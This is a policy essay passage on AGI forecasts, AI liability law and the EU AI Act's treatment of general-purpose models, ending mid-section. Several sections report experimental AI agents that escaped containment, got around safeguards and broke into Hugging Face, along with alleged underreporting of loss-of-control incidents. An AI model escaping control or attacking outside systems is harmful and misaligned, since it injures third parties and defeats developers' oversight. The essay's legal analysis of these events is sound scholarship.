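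| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | Nearly all non-physical work, better than 90% of professionals | Median expert: 2050, if before 2100 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Virtually all tasks, better than top experts | 35–65% before 2028 |

The definitions differ too much for the rows to show a clear trend. Wording alone can move the answers by ten to fifteen years, according to Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the policy research organisation RAND. The spring 2026 result also makes AGI look closer than the experts expected. The median expert gave only an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100, so the overall chance by 2050 is about 40%, and it reaches 50% somewhere between 2050 and 2065.

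The AI Futures Project's forecast depends heavily on one piece of evidence from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues extended this and other trends forward and concluded that AI able to replace a company's whole research staff would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They wrote quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors. Later that month, Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027.

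Nobody can yet score these forecasts, but short-range predictions offer some evidence about who has expected progress to be too slow or too fast. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it somewhat less, and the heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic. An earlier study, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, also found that experts and superforecasters underestimated AI performance on three standard tests.

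One exception is the group described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, whose median forecast was mostly accurate on tests of AI research skills. Half of the group expected human-level AI by 2030, so it was not a sceptical group. But Sarma and colleagues point out that someone who is good at predicting next year's test scores may still be bad at predicting AGI.

"Decades away" was thus a fair summary of the middle of expert opinion in 2016, but it left out the real chance of early arrival, which a government preparing for a disaster has to consider. The council had also relied on a consensus of private-sector experts. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) reports that by April 2025 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. They have a commercial interest in saying so, but anyone who trusted the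 industry's view in 2016 needs a reason to distrust it now.

### Would people see it coming?

Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars assumes that people would see the danger coming well in advance. A Martian colony would take years to fill up, everyone could count the settlers, and sending fewer ships would solve the problem. But the dispute is about whether dangerous AI would develop that slowly and visibly.

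Ng himself gave a reason for doubt. In *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, he wrote that almost all the value of deep learning still came from hand-labelled examples, whose supply limited what AI could do. Methods that needed no labels could use far more data. Everyone hoped for a breakthrough in these methods, he wrote, but "none of us can predict when there will be one". The breakthrough came with foundation models, which learn first from unlabelled text.

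The White House council had asked researchers what the warning signs of general AI would be. Some named success at broad, loosely defined jobs, such as a robot doing all routine housecleaning as well as a person. Others expected a single method to replace several specialised ones. Others looked for transfer learning, in which training on one task helps with another, so that a program trained to translate English into Spanish would quickly learn to write poetry in Russian. By early 2023 ChatGPT could translate and write verse in many languages, but no robot could clean a house as well as a person. The council had not said what the government should do if only some of the signs appeared.

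Sarma and colleagues observe that AI has since passed professional examinations and reached top scores on tests that their designers expected to stay hard for years, and that no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Lawmakers in Brussels did react to ChatGPT, but only after millions of people were using it. The council had also foreseen that competition might make companies more secretive, which would make progress harder to follow.

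Advance warning of general AI helps only if it leaves enough time to prepare. Obama was thinking of decades. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, who follow AI progress for a living, wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly changed. Less than three months later, they reported an acceleration that even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance.

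### The same policies either way

The council claimed that the right near-term policies were almost identical whether or not the fears were justified. This is the most interesting part of its reassurance, because it does not depend on knowing when general AI would arrive. In 2016 some of the most worried people nearly agreed. MIRI called the report's recommendations on AGI reasonable, and Soares had advised against broad regulation and recommended research on safety and control.

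Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, disagreed. The council had written that many people compared the promise of AI with that of mobile computing. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, Hibbard (2016) replied that the right comparison was the first appearance of life on Earth and the evolution of the human brain. He suspected that the officials understood this but did not want to alarm the public. He argued that underestimating AI led them to make weak recommendations about openness. They asked for transparency in certain federally funded state and local systems, but he believed the public had a right to know the purpose and workings of every advanced AI system. He also wanted the government to detect and analyse powerful AI systems around the world, as it does with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

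Hibbard's case for transparency partly supports the council. To show why companies need watching, he cited Volkswagen, which used secret software to cheat on emissions tests, and that software was clearly narrow. But the case for a worldwide search for powerful AI systems does depend on what one expects AI to become, because no government would pay for such a search to keep track of translation programs.

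Sarma and colleagues sort policies by whether their value depends on when transformative AI arrives. Expertise inside government, the ability to test AI systems, and forums for international coordination are worth having whether it arrives in 2030 or 2050. Strict safety requirements in the near term make sense only if it may come soon, and a wait-and-see approach to jobs makes sense only if it will not. The council's claim therefore held for the first steps, which were cheap and useful in any case, but it fails for expensive measures. Lifland and colleagues, for example, want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, which would be a very costly mistake if general AI were forty years away.

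Someone still has to take even the steps that require few resources. "The same policies either way" is a reason to start safety work at once. It becomes a reason to wait only if people remember the conclusion that superintelligence should have little impact on policy and forget the research that was supposed to go with it.

### Talk of general AI as a distraction

Some of those who offered this reassurance also argued that worrying was harmful. Ng thought fear of "evil killer AI" was already leading policymakers to misallocate resources "to address a phantom" when they should be preparing for job losses. In 2017 he told the Stanford Graduate School of Business that the hype about evil AI was being used to whitewash the problem of lost jobs. Hagemann was more concerned about losing benefits such as better screening for autism, and feared that the mere possibility of superintelligence would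 lead officials to overlook them.

The worry is reasonable because attention and money are limited. Sarma and colleagues extend it to regulation, arguing that rules written too early for speculative dangers can favour large companies over small ones and discourage useful research, and that nobody can count the inventions that were never attempted. They also note that if a small chance of catastrophe justifies any expense, there is no point at which to stop adding precautions.

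The record of 2016 gives little sign that this distraction was happening in Washington. The White House council gave most of its attention to existing applications and promised a separate report on automation and jobs, which was Ng's own priority. The two concerns also overlap, since the safety engineering that the AAAI requested would help with a trading program now and with a more general system later. They do compete when a legislature has time for only one bill, or when a company talks about distant catastrophe to avoid questions about the product it sells today. That is a reason to watch how people use the argument about general AI, but it doesn't affect whether the argument is correct.

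### The argument in 2025 and 2026

People still offer the reassurance, but they seldom base it on the claim that today's AI is narrow. They now usually dispute how soon more capable AI will arrive. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* contrasts forecasts like this one with a survey of experts. The spring 2026 panel's median of 2050 supports the same reassurance. But the panel's near-term forecasts have been slow too. Its experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete, four times out of five, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model.

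Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make another version of the argument in their essay "AI as Normal Technology". They accept that AI is becoming more capable but question how quickly this will matter. Sarma and colleagues cite them for the point that a new ability may not help attackers much if practical obstacles stand in the way. This is a better argument than the one from narrowness because it still holds once systems have a wide range of abilities. But Sarma and colleagues make an exception for dangerous abilities. They consider a model that can help design a pathogen a concern as soon as it exists, even if few people have access to it.

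Sceptics can no longer speak for the profession as confidently as Smith did for the AAAI in 2016. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. Researchers can favour this without expecting general AI soon, but their position is hard to reconcile with the advice that there is nothing yet to worry about.

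## What did the distinction do to the debate over liability?

When an AI system injures someone, a court has to decide who, if anyone, must pay. European lawmakers first approached the question with the robots of science fiction in mind, and experts told them, much as they were telling the public, that real machines are far more limited. The experts' view largely prevailed, and the law came to treat AI as a product for which people and companies are responsible. This approach suits a system with one job better than it suits a chatbot.

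### Parliament's "electronic persons"

The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* is a resolution asking the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to propose a law on robots. Parliament adopted it in February 2017 by 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions, according to its official summary. The resolution opens with Frankenstein's monster, the myth of Pygmalion, the Golem of Prague and Čapek's robots as examples of a long-standing fantasy of building intelligent machines.

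In the legal argument that follows, members defined autonomy as the ability to take decisions and carry them out in the world without outside control. They reasoned that the more autonomous a robot is, the less anyone can regard it as a simple tool of its maker, owner or user. Existing rules made people liable when they could have foreseen and avoided the robot's harmful behaviour. Members thought that if the robot had decided for itself, nobody could use those rules to establish who should pay. They also doubted that product liability would cover such cases, because a victim had to prove that the product was defective, and a robot that learned from its own experience might do harm that nobody could have predicted.

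All of this concerned autonomy rather than range of tasks. Parliament's list of features for a "smart robot" included sensors or data exchange, behaviour that adapts to the surroundings, and at least a minor physical body, but not the number of tasks the robot could do. A robotic lawnmower might qualify, but ChatGPT would not because it has no body.

The argument is weak where it infers from a robot's independence that no person is responsible. A dog decides for itself whether to bite, and in many countries its owner has to pay anyway. Members acknowledged in the same passage that makers, owners or users could be strictly liable for a robot, meaning liable without having done anything wrong. The gap they described therefore existed only where no such rule applied.

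They asked the Commission to study several remedies, including compulsory insurance, a compensation fund, and limited liability for makers and owners who paid into such a fund. The last was to create, "in the long run", a legal status for the most sophisticated robots as "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused. Members also wrote that, at least for the present, responsibility "must lie with a human and not a robot".

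Mady Delvaux, the member who led the work, had in mind something like the legal status of a company, which can own property and sue or be sued. In Maastricht University's *The timeline of e-personhood*, Konstantinos Amoiridis quotes her as saying the aim was not to give robots human rights but to ensure that a robot remained "a machine with a human backing it". Many readers understood the phrase "electronic persons" differently.

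### The experts' letter and Parliament's change of mind

In March 2018 Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois, wrote an open letter to the Commission opposing electronic personhood, according to the RENFORCE Blog (2018). More than 150 experts in robotics, AI, law, medicine and ethics signed it. *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU* (Cuddy, 2018) quotes them calling the idea "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic". The signatories believed that Parliament had relied on "an overvaluation of the actual capabilities of even the most advanced robots", as quoted in The Irish Times' *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction*. They also blamed science fiction and a few sensational press announcements.

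This argument applied AI's narrowness to law. It described the robots of 2018 fairly, but it could not settle the question of personhood, because the law does not require a legal person to be clever. The law treats a shell company with no staff as a person, but not a chimpanzee. An objection to electronic persons based only on robots' limited abilities would also weaken whenever the robots improved.

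The signatories had a better argument, which does not depend on what robots can do. As UP' Magazine reports, they pointed out that a company has human beings who represent and direct it, while a robot with its own legal personhood would not. Nevejans and the roboticist Noel Sharkey also feared that manufacturers would use the robots' legal status to avoid paying. Parliament's suggestion of limited liability for makers who paid into a fund gave this fear some basis. If a delivery robot with a €10,000 fund causes an injury that costs €500,000, and the robot alone is liable, the victim is left €490,000 short. A law could avoid this by keeping the maker liable as well, but then the robot's legal personhood would be of little benefit to the victim.

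In October 2020 the European Parliament rejected the idea of giving AI systems legal personality. It adopted *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions, according to its record of the vote. Members now wrote that legal personality was "not necessary", because harm from AI systems is nearly always the result of someone building, deploying or interfering with them.

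Members still conceded the difficulty raised in 2017, that it might be impossible to trace a harmful act to any particular human decision. They proposed holding liable whoever creates, maintains or controls the risk, as the law already does with car owners, so that courts would not need to find that decision. Operators of autonomous systems on a high-risk list would be strictly liable and would have to carry insurance. For other systems, courts would presume that the operator was at fault unless it proved it had taken proper care. "Operator" included both the business using the system and any other company that continuously controlled its features and supplied its data.

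The Commission never turned this scheme into law, but it kept the premise that an AI system is a thing people make and use, so the people and firms involved are liable for the damage it causes.

### Foreseeable use, with an X-ray reader and a chatbot

Under this arrangement, liability depends mostly on two older parts of the law, negligence and product liability. To prove negligence, the victim has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. In a product liability claim, the victim usually has to show that the product was defective, but not that the maker was careless. Both depend on foreseeable use. Reasonable care means guarding against reasonably foreseeable harm, and a court considers how safe a product should be in the ways people can be expected to use it.

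Suppose a company sells hospitals a program for finding pneumonia in adults' chest X-rays, and has stated what the program is for, which scanners it works with and how often it misses pneumonia in trials. The program misses a case, and the patient becomes seriously ill. If it misses far more cases than stated, it is probably defective. If the hospital used it with an unsupported scanner, the court can ask whether the company should have expected this and warned against it, and whether the hospital ignored the warning. If someone used it on a dog's X-ray, the company has a strong defence. The dispute may be expensive, but both sides know what evidence to look for.

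Suppose a man tells a general chatbot about his chest pain, and it replies that he probably has heartburn. He stays at home and has a heart attack. The provider did not sell the chatbot as a medical device, and its terms of use advise against relying on it for diagnosis. But the provider would struggle to argue that it could not foresee a medical question, since people often ask chatbots about their health. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that at least eight states were already suing OpenAI over ChatGPT, partly for giving dangerous medical advice.

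Foreseeability is therefore easy to establish, but it no longer narrows the dispute. A single provider can foresee questions about wiring a house, leaving a violent husband, feeding a baby and thousands of other matters in which a bad answer could hurt someone. Requiring the provider to guard against all of them would give it a duty with no clear limit, while letting a disclaimer exclude them all would leave it with almost no duty for uses it profits from.

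The standard of safety for the chatbot is also unclear. A program that reads X-rays has a stated error rate, which a court can compare with that of a radiologist or a rival program. A court might reasonably compare the chatbot with a doctor, a search engine or a well-read friend, and the chatbot would look dangerous, adequate or excellent depending on the choice. If a company has built its own health app on the chatbot's underlying model, with instructions that the model's developer never saw, the court also has to decide whether the fault lay in the model, the instructions or both.

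The remedy is difficult too. Suppose people ask the chatbot ten million questions a week about symptoms, and one answer in a million wrongly persuades somebody with a serious illness to wait. The provider can expect about ten such cases a week, but can't say in which conversations they will occur. Making the chatbot refuse medical questions would prevent all ten, but it would also remove the other 9,999,990 answers, including some that would have sent people to hospital in time. American courts often judge a product's design by asking whether a reasonable alternative would have been safer, but for a general chatbot, an alternative that is safer for one user may be worse for another.

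These difficulties do not mean that AI is too unpredictable for ordinary law. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) challenges the common claim that this unpredictability prevents claimants from proving causation, a claim many scholars use to argue for a special liability regime. The chatbot example partly supports Herbosch. Nobody could predict that particular answer about heartburn, but anyone could predict that some answers of that kind would be wrong, and courts do not normally require a defendant to have foreseen an accident in every detail. Courts must still decide how much care is enough for a product with no fixed list of uses. The EU's AI Act, which relies on the provider's intended purpose, ran into the same problem.

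### What European law covers

In 2024 the EU replaced its 1985 Product Liability Directive. The new version settles one old argument by defining software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on a person's own device or over the internet. As adopted, the directive applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 rules continue to cover older products.

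Several of the directive's provisions address concerns raised in 2017. Judges deciding whether a product is defective must consider its reasonably foreseeable use and any ability to keep learning after release. A manufacturer can remain liable for defects caused by later software updates under its control. A court may presume a defect, or its link to the harm, if the victim shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The directive covers medically recognised psychological harm as well as physical injury.

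The case of the man with chest pain is less clear, because the directive's preamble distinguishes software, which is a product, from information, which is not. The EU's Court of Justice had drawn a similar line in 2021, in a case about an Austrian newspaper that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the columnist had meant minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a toxic reaction, but the court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

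A program that reads X-rays also produces information, but that is its whole function, so if it gives the wrong reading, it plainly does not work. A chatbot that gives bad advice can be seen either as a malfunctioning machine or as something more like a newspaper that printed bad advice. The first view seems better when the software composed the answer for one person's symptoms, since no human author wrote it. Courts have not settled the question.

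In September 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to accompany the revised directive and cover claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Victims who cannot use the product rules must therefore rely on the member states' differing laws.

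The gap matters most when AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with limited human direction, harm outsiders. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The Product Liability Directive would not help a victim like Hugging Face, because it compensates only natural persons and OpenAI had not yet put the experimental models on the market. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that such incidents, including harm during testing, have intensified the argument over responsibility. Jahangir interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps left by the withdrawal and the case for a new European approach.

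### Is a chatbot a product in American law?

American courts have had to answer this without a statute like Europe's. The best-known case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in 2024. He had spent months talking to chatbots on its app, Character.AI. The company asked the federal court in Florida to dismiss the case, but in May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of it proceed.

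Conway treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about defects in its design, such as an alleged failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas and expressions in the conversations. This distinction is close to the one between software and information in the European directive, and it is just as hard to apply to a chatbot. A missing age check is clearly a matter of design, but encouraging a lonely teenager's attachment to a chatbot is partly a design choice and partly a matter of what the chatbot says.

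The ruling only allowed the claim to go ahead. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury considered whether the app was defective. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* treats the case as an early sign that courts will apply product liability to AI. It also points out that a chatbot that was safe at launch may become harmful after taking in new data.

The state lawsuits show how unsettled the question is. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT on ten counts, including negligence, strict liability, misrepresentation and public nuisance (PPC Land, 2026). The range of claims suggests that the state was unsure which legal theory fits a chatbot. In Congress, the proposed AI LEAD Act would settle the question by statute. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) explains that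 developers could face claims for defective design, failure to warn and strict liability, and that businesses deploying a system could be liable for modifying it without permission or misusing it.

### California's case against OpenAI

California took another route in November 2026, when its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. About 700 agents took part in the attack over roughly two and a half days. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the suit relies on the state's law against unfair business practices and on public nuisance, the legal term for interfering with rights that a whole community shares. Lawyers have traditionally used public nuisance against things like smoke or blocked roads. Bonta does not need to show that the experimental models were products or that anyone had bought them.

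In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta insists, as the 2018 letter did, that human beings are responsible, and he too dismisses science fiction, rejecting the "science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI that the attack had evoked. But the experts in 2018 thought that robots were too limited to be anything but tools, while Bonta alleges that OpenAI's models can find unknown weaknesses in computer networks and carry out cyberattacks by themselves, and that this is why the company should have contained them.

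Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and also says that the models "do not behave predictably". These statements are compatible, because a developer can foresee that releasing a model without safeguards is dangerous even if it cannot predict exactly what the model will do. Bonta argues that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment and missed signs that agents had already got out. On this view, the breadth of a model's abilities makes foreseeability easier to prove, because the court asks what the developer knew the model could do and does not have to ask what the model was for.

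No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit singled the company out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. That answer may help OpenAI against the charge that it behaved worse than its competitors, but it does little to show that the attack was unforeseeable.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents, after disclosing only 27 publicly. He wants a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents against both named OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000, a trivial sum for such a company. The total could be far larger if the court counted every customer OpenAI had misled. Bonta also wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged violations. He is also asking for a court order requiring it to change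 how it works, which would probably matter more.

### Who should pay when an agent acts on its own?

The attack divided politicians over federal law too. By October 2026 the White House was presenting lawsuits, rather than new rules, as the way to keep AI safe. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that experts doubt existing American law covers agents that act on their own. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects conflict over who will pay.

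Several members of Congress want to clarify liability through legislation. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of agents liable for hacking under both civil and criminal law (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Hawley's call for new regulation put him at odds with much of his party (Roll Call, 2026, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*). Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

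The SAFE AI Act, another discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer. Under this rule, the victim of an attack like the one on Hugging Face would not need to identify a defect or the model's purpose, and the developer could not defend itself by saying it never meant the agents to break in.

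The rule fits the chatbot much less well. The man with chest pain was a user, not a third party, and the chatbot answered him, as its developer intended, but answered badly. The rule also would not obviously apply when a criminal tells a model to attack a hospital and the model carries out the instruction. The draft bases liability on autonomy, as Parliament's 2017 resolution did, and leaves most of the problems that arise from a system's breadth to other law.

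### Strict liability for general-purpose models

Some of these difficulties would disappear if developers of general-purpose models were strictly liable for the harm their models cause. A court would not have to decide how much care is enough for a product with thousands of uses, or which alternative design was reasonable. Victims, who cannot inspect a model or the company's tests, would not have to prove that the developer made a mistake. The cost would fall on the developer, which knows most about the risk and can do most to reduce it.

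Strict liability would also affect whether a developer runs a risky experiment. Under negligence, a company that takes all reasonable precautions pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it has no financial reason to run fewer experiments. Under strict liability, it pays for those accidents too. The argument for strict liability is strongest when the people harmed are outsiders like Hugging Face, which gained nothing from OpenAI's test and never agreed to take part. Many legal systems already apply strict liability to wild animals and explosives.

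The case for strict liability is weaker for ordinary uses. A developer whose chatbot helps a thousand people recognise a heart attack earns only a little from each of them, but it might have to pay the full cost of the one time the advice was wrong. It could sensibly refuse all medical questions, even if that left the public worse off. The maker of software that reads X-rays can include the expected cost of errors in the price of each scan, but the developer of a general chatbot has to set one price for people asking about chest pain and people asking for a poem.

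The "light-touch" federal framework that The Fulcrum describes would not hold developers responsible when third parties misuse their tools, and would have Congress avoid open-ended liability. There is good reason to protect developers when someone deliberately extracts harmful help from a model with sensible safeguards, but less reason if the developers knew the safeguards were easy to defeat. That reason does not apply when an agent breaks into a company without being told to, so a politician can consistently oppose liability for misuse and support it for runaway agents.

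Strict liability would not end arguments about causation either. The man's lawyer would still have to show that the man would have gone to hospital if the chatbot had answered differently. The threat of damages also deters less when the harm exceeds what a company owns. A firm worth $1 billion faces the same maximum loss whether its model causes $1 billion of harm or $100 billion. Compulsory insurance could help with moderate losses, but Parliament warned in 2020 that insurers had little data for pricing such risks.

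ARI's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), a report on harm by AI agents, contrasts ordinary liability, the "stick", with immunity for developers who accept measures such as outside audits and disclosure. Immunity might make companies more open about their failures, which they have reason to hide if admissions can be used against them in court. But victims would bear the losses that the audits failed to prevent, unless someone else compensated them.

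A middle course would keep fault-based liability for bad advice and misuse but make developers strictly liable when their agents harm outsiders without being instructed to. Parliament's 2020 scheme also combined the two kinds of liability, but it applied strict liability according to a list of high-risk systems and the sectors where people used them. A general model is hard to place on such a list, because the same model may advise a surgeon and write a birthday card. Parliament did provide for strict liability for unlisted systems that repeatedly caused serious harm, so a general model could be covered, but only after those incidents.

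### Legal personhood again

The vote of 2020 did not end the argument over electronic persons. *Refusing to award legal personality to AI*, a reply to Parliament, defends the idea from the victim's point of view. A person harmed by AI may face developers, deployers and suppliers in several countries, linked by contracts the victim has never seen. If the AI system were a legal person, the victim would have one identifiable party to sue. The reply also rejects Parliament's pairing of legal personality with human conscience, since companies are legal persons and have no conscience either. This is a better case than the one from 2017 because it doesn't depend on how clever or independent the machine is, so it would apply to a narrow credit-scoring program as much as to a general agent.

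The weakness of relying on a single defendant is still that the defendant may be unable to pay the victim. The reply concedes that companies might use an AI's legal status to deflect liability, perhaps with self-driving cars. Parliament's method makes everyone who controls the risk liable together, so the victim has several defendants who can pay, and they divide the cost among themselves afterwards.

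Autonomous agents have made the question of legal personhood more practical, but they have also shown how hard it would be to decide what counts as the person. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and a law could treat each agent, the model they ran on or the whole group as a person. A company is easier to identify because it has a register entry, directors and accounts, while an operator can start and delete copies of an agent in seconds. Courts can use an agent's behaviour as evidence without making it a defendant. Records of the goal it was pursuing, the consequences it predicted and the safeguards it got around could help show what its developer ought to have known.

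Some American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI in advance. Idaho did so in 2022 and Utah in 2024, with laws that also deny personhood to animals and parts of the natural environment. Florida's suit moves even further from the idea of an electronic person. The Florida Attorney General asks the court to look past OpenAI's corporate entities, which are already legal persons, and hold Altman personally liable.

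## How did the EU AI Act deal with models that have no single purpose?

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act sets duties that companies must meet before anyone is harmed, whereas liability law applies afterwards. Lawmakers therefore had to decide in advance which AI needed those duties. The European Commission's first draft based this on each system's purpose. That left no clear place for a model that people could use for almost anything, and governments, companies and members of the European Parliament argued about such models for two years. The final Act, which came into force in August 2024, keeps the original rules for AI products with a particular use and adds separate rules for general-purpose models, based on what the models can do.

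### The proposal of April 2021

The Commission proposed to ban a few uses of AI, set strict requirements for "high-risk" systems and leave most others alone. High-risk systems included safety components of products such as machinery, and systems for listed uses such as hiring, credit scoring and marking exams. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider would have to assess its risks, check the training data, write technical documentation and make sure a person could supervise it.

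Whether a system was high-risk depended on its intended purpose. The Act defines this as the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions, as described in the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The definition appears unchanged in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). When a company sells software "for ranking job applicants", its own description therefore determines whether the software is high-risk. The Act also covers foreseeable misuse, but defines this as a departure from the intended purpose, so a system needs a purpose before anyone can misuse it in this sense.

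The idea came from product safety law. *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) argues that it suited the AI that policymakers had in mind, and gives the example of COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. A probation officer entered a few facts, such as the defendant's age and number of earlier arrests, and a statistical formula produced a score. Black defendants were more often wrongly marked as likely to reoffend than comparable white defendants were. COMPAS had one job, and people attributed its faults mainly to its data, so an official who understood the job knew roughly what to check.

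By 2021 some important systems no longer had a single purpose. The Commission's white paper of February 2020 had judged risk by sector and intended use. Four months later OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model with no particular purpose, but the Commission kept the same approach in its 2021 proposal. Boine and Rolnick call this path dependence, meaning that earlier decisions shaped the law even after the technology had changed. Suppliers of models had reason to like the result. GitHub (2023), a Microsoft-owned company that hosts software code, welcomed a passage in the proposal's preamble. It read the passage as confirming that supplying a pre-trained model did not in itself count as putting an AI system on the market.

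### Slovenia's exclusion and France's reversal

In November 2021, Slovenia held the rotating chair of the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate EU laws, and proposed a new Article 52a on general-purpose AI systems. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) reproduces the drafters' explanation, which described these systems as able to perform "generally applicable functions" such as speech recognition, question answering and translation. The drafters wrote that such systems "should not be considered as having an intended purpose", so selling one would not trigger any duties. Anyone who then used the system for a high-risk purpose, or built it into a product with such a purpose, would become the provider and take on all the duties, even if they had not modified it.

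The 2021 proposal tied duties to a system's purpose, so the developer of a system without a specific purpose would have had none. This would have rewarded vagueness, because a developer that advertised its model for hiring would have had duties, but could have avoided them by advertising the same model for "language tasks".

The drafters also used "general-purpose" in an unusual sense, to mean that people could use a system in many settings, even if it did only one task. A speech recogniser does one task, so it is narrow AI by the usual definition, but it qualified as general-purpose because people could use it in cars, hospitals and call centres.

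France took over the chair in January 2022. Its draft of 13 May, the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), kept a similar definition but reversed its legal effect. If customers might use a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose, or as part of a high-risk product, its provider would have to meet the high-risk requirements on risk management, training data, technical documentation, instructions, accuracy and security. The draft left out the requirements on automatic record-keeping and human oversight, which depend more on the finished product. The provider would assess its own compliance, keep the documentation for ten years and give other companies the information they needed to comply.

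The French drafters specified that, for systems with no single purpose, "intended purpose" would mean "possible use" in a high-risk system. This removed the assumption that each system has one purpose, but it also gave developers a very long list of uses to consider.

There were two exemptions. The first covered small and medium-sized companies, although a small company can produce a model that many people use. The second covered providers that excluded high-risk uses in their instructions. A provider had to do this in good faith, and the exclusion would not count if it had sufficient reason to think that people might misuse the system. It would also have to act if it learned of "statistically significant trends" of misuse. The developer of a popular language model nearly always has reason to expect some misuse, so the second exemption might have protected few of the companies that wanted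 it.

### The case against including the models, and the case for it

In September 2022, BSA (2022), which represents business software companies, led ten industry associations in urging the EU to leave general-purpose AI out of the Act. They argued that including it would undo the principle of matching duties to risk, burden low-risk AI with retroactive duties that were "virtually impossible" to meet, damage open-source development, and slow the adoption of AI in Europe. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) later argued similarly that general-purpose systems were neutral in risk and purpose, and that the law should return to regulating particular uses.

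The complaint about impossible obligations was a strong objection to the French draft. The Commission's list of high-risk uses covered eight areas, including policing, border control, education and employment. A developer would have had to work out how its model might fail in each area without knowing who the customer was, who would be affected or who would check the results. The worry about open-source development was also reasonable, because the French definition expressly covered open-source systems, and volunteers who publish a model can do little to monitor how others use it.

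The associations' description of the models as "low-risk" is harder to accept. They wanted the law to judge risk by use, and by that standard a model with no single purpose has no fixed level of risk. They could say only that most uses of a model are harmless. Their objections are better reasons for giving developers lighter duties than for giving them none.

Boine and Rolnick thought the Act had a significant gap without rules for these models, because a growing number of systems had no intended purpose. There is also a practical reason to include developers, since a company that rents access to a language model cannot inspect its training data or retrain it. A flaw in the model may affect a thousand companies that build on it, and each would have to discover it separately. Some harms also involve no high-risk product, for example when someone uses a chatbot to plan a cyberattack.

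But Boine and Rolnick also criticised the EU's solution, comparing the addition of such rules to a law built around end uses to fitting "a square peg into a round hole". The drafts show that officials had noticed the gap in the Act at least a year before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, not after it, as Boine and Rolnick wrote. The release did make the question far more urgent.

### From ChatGPT to the final deal

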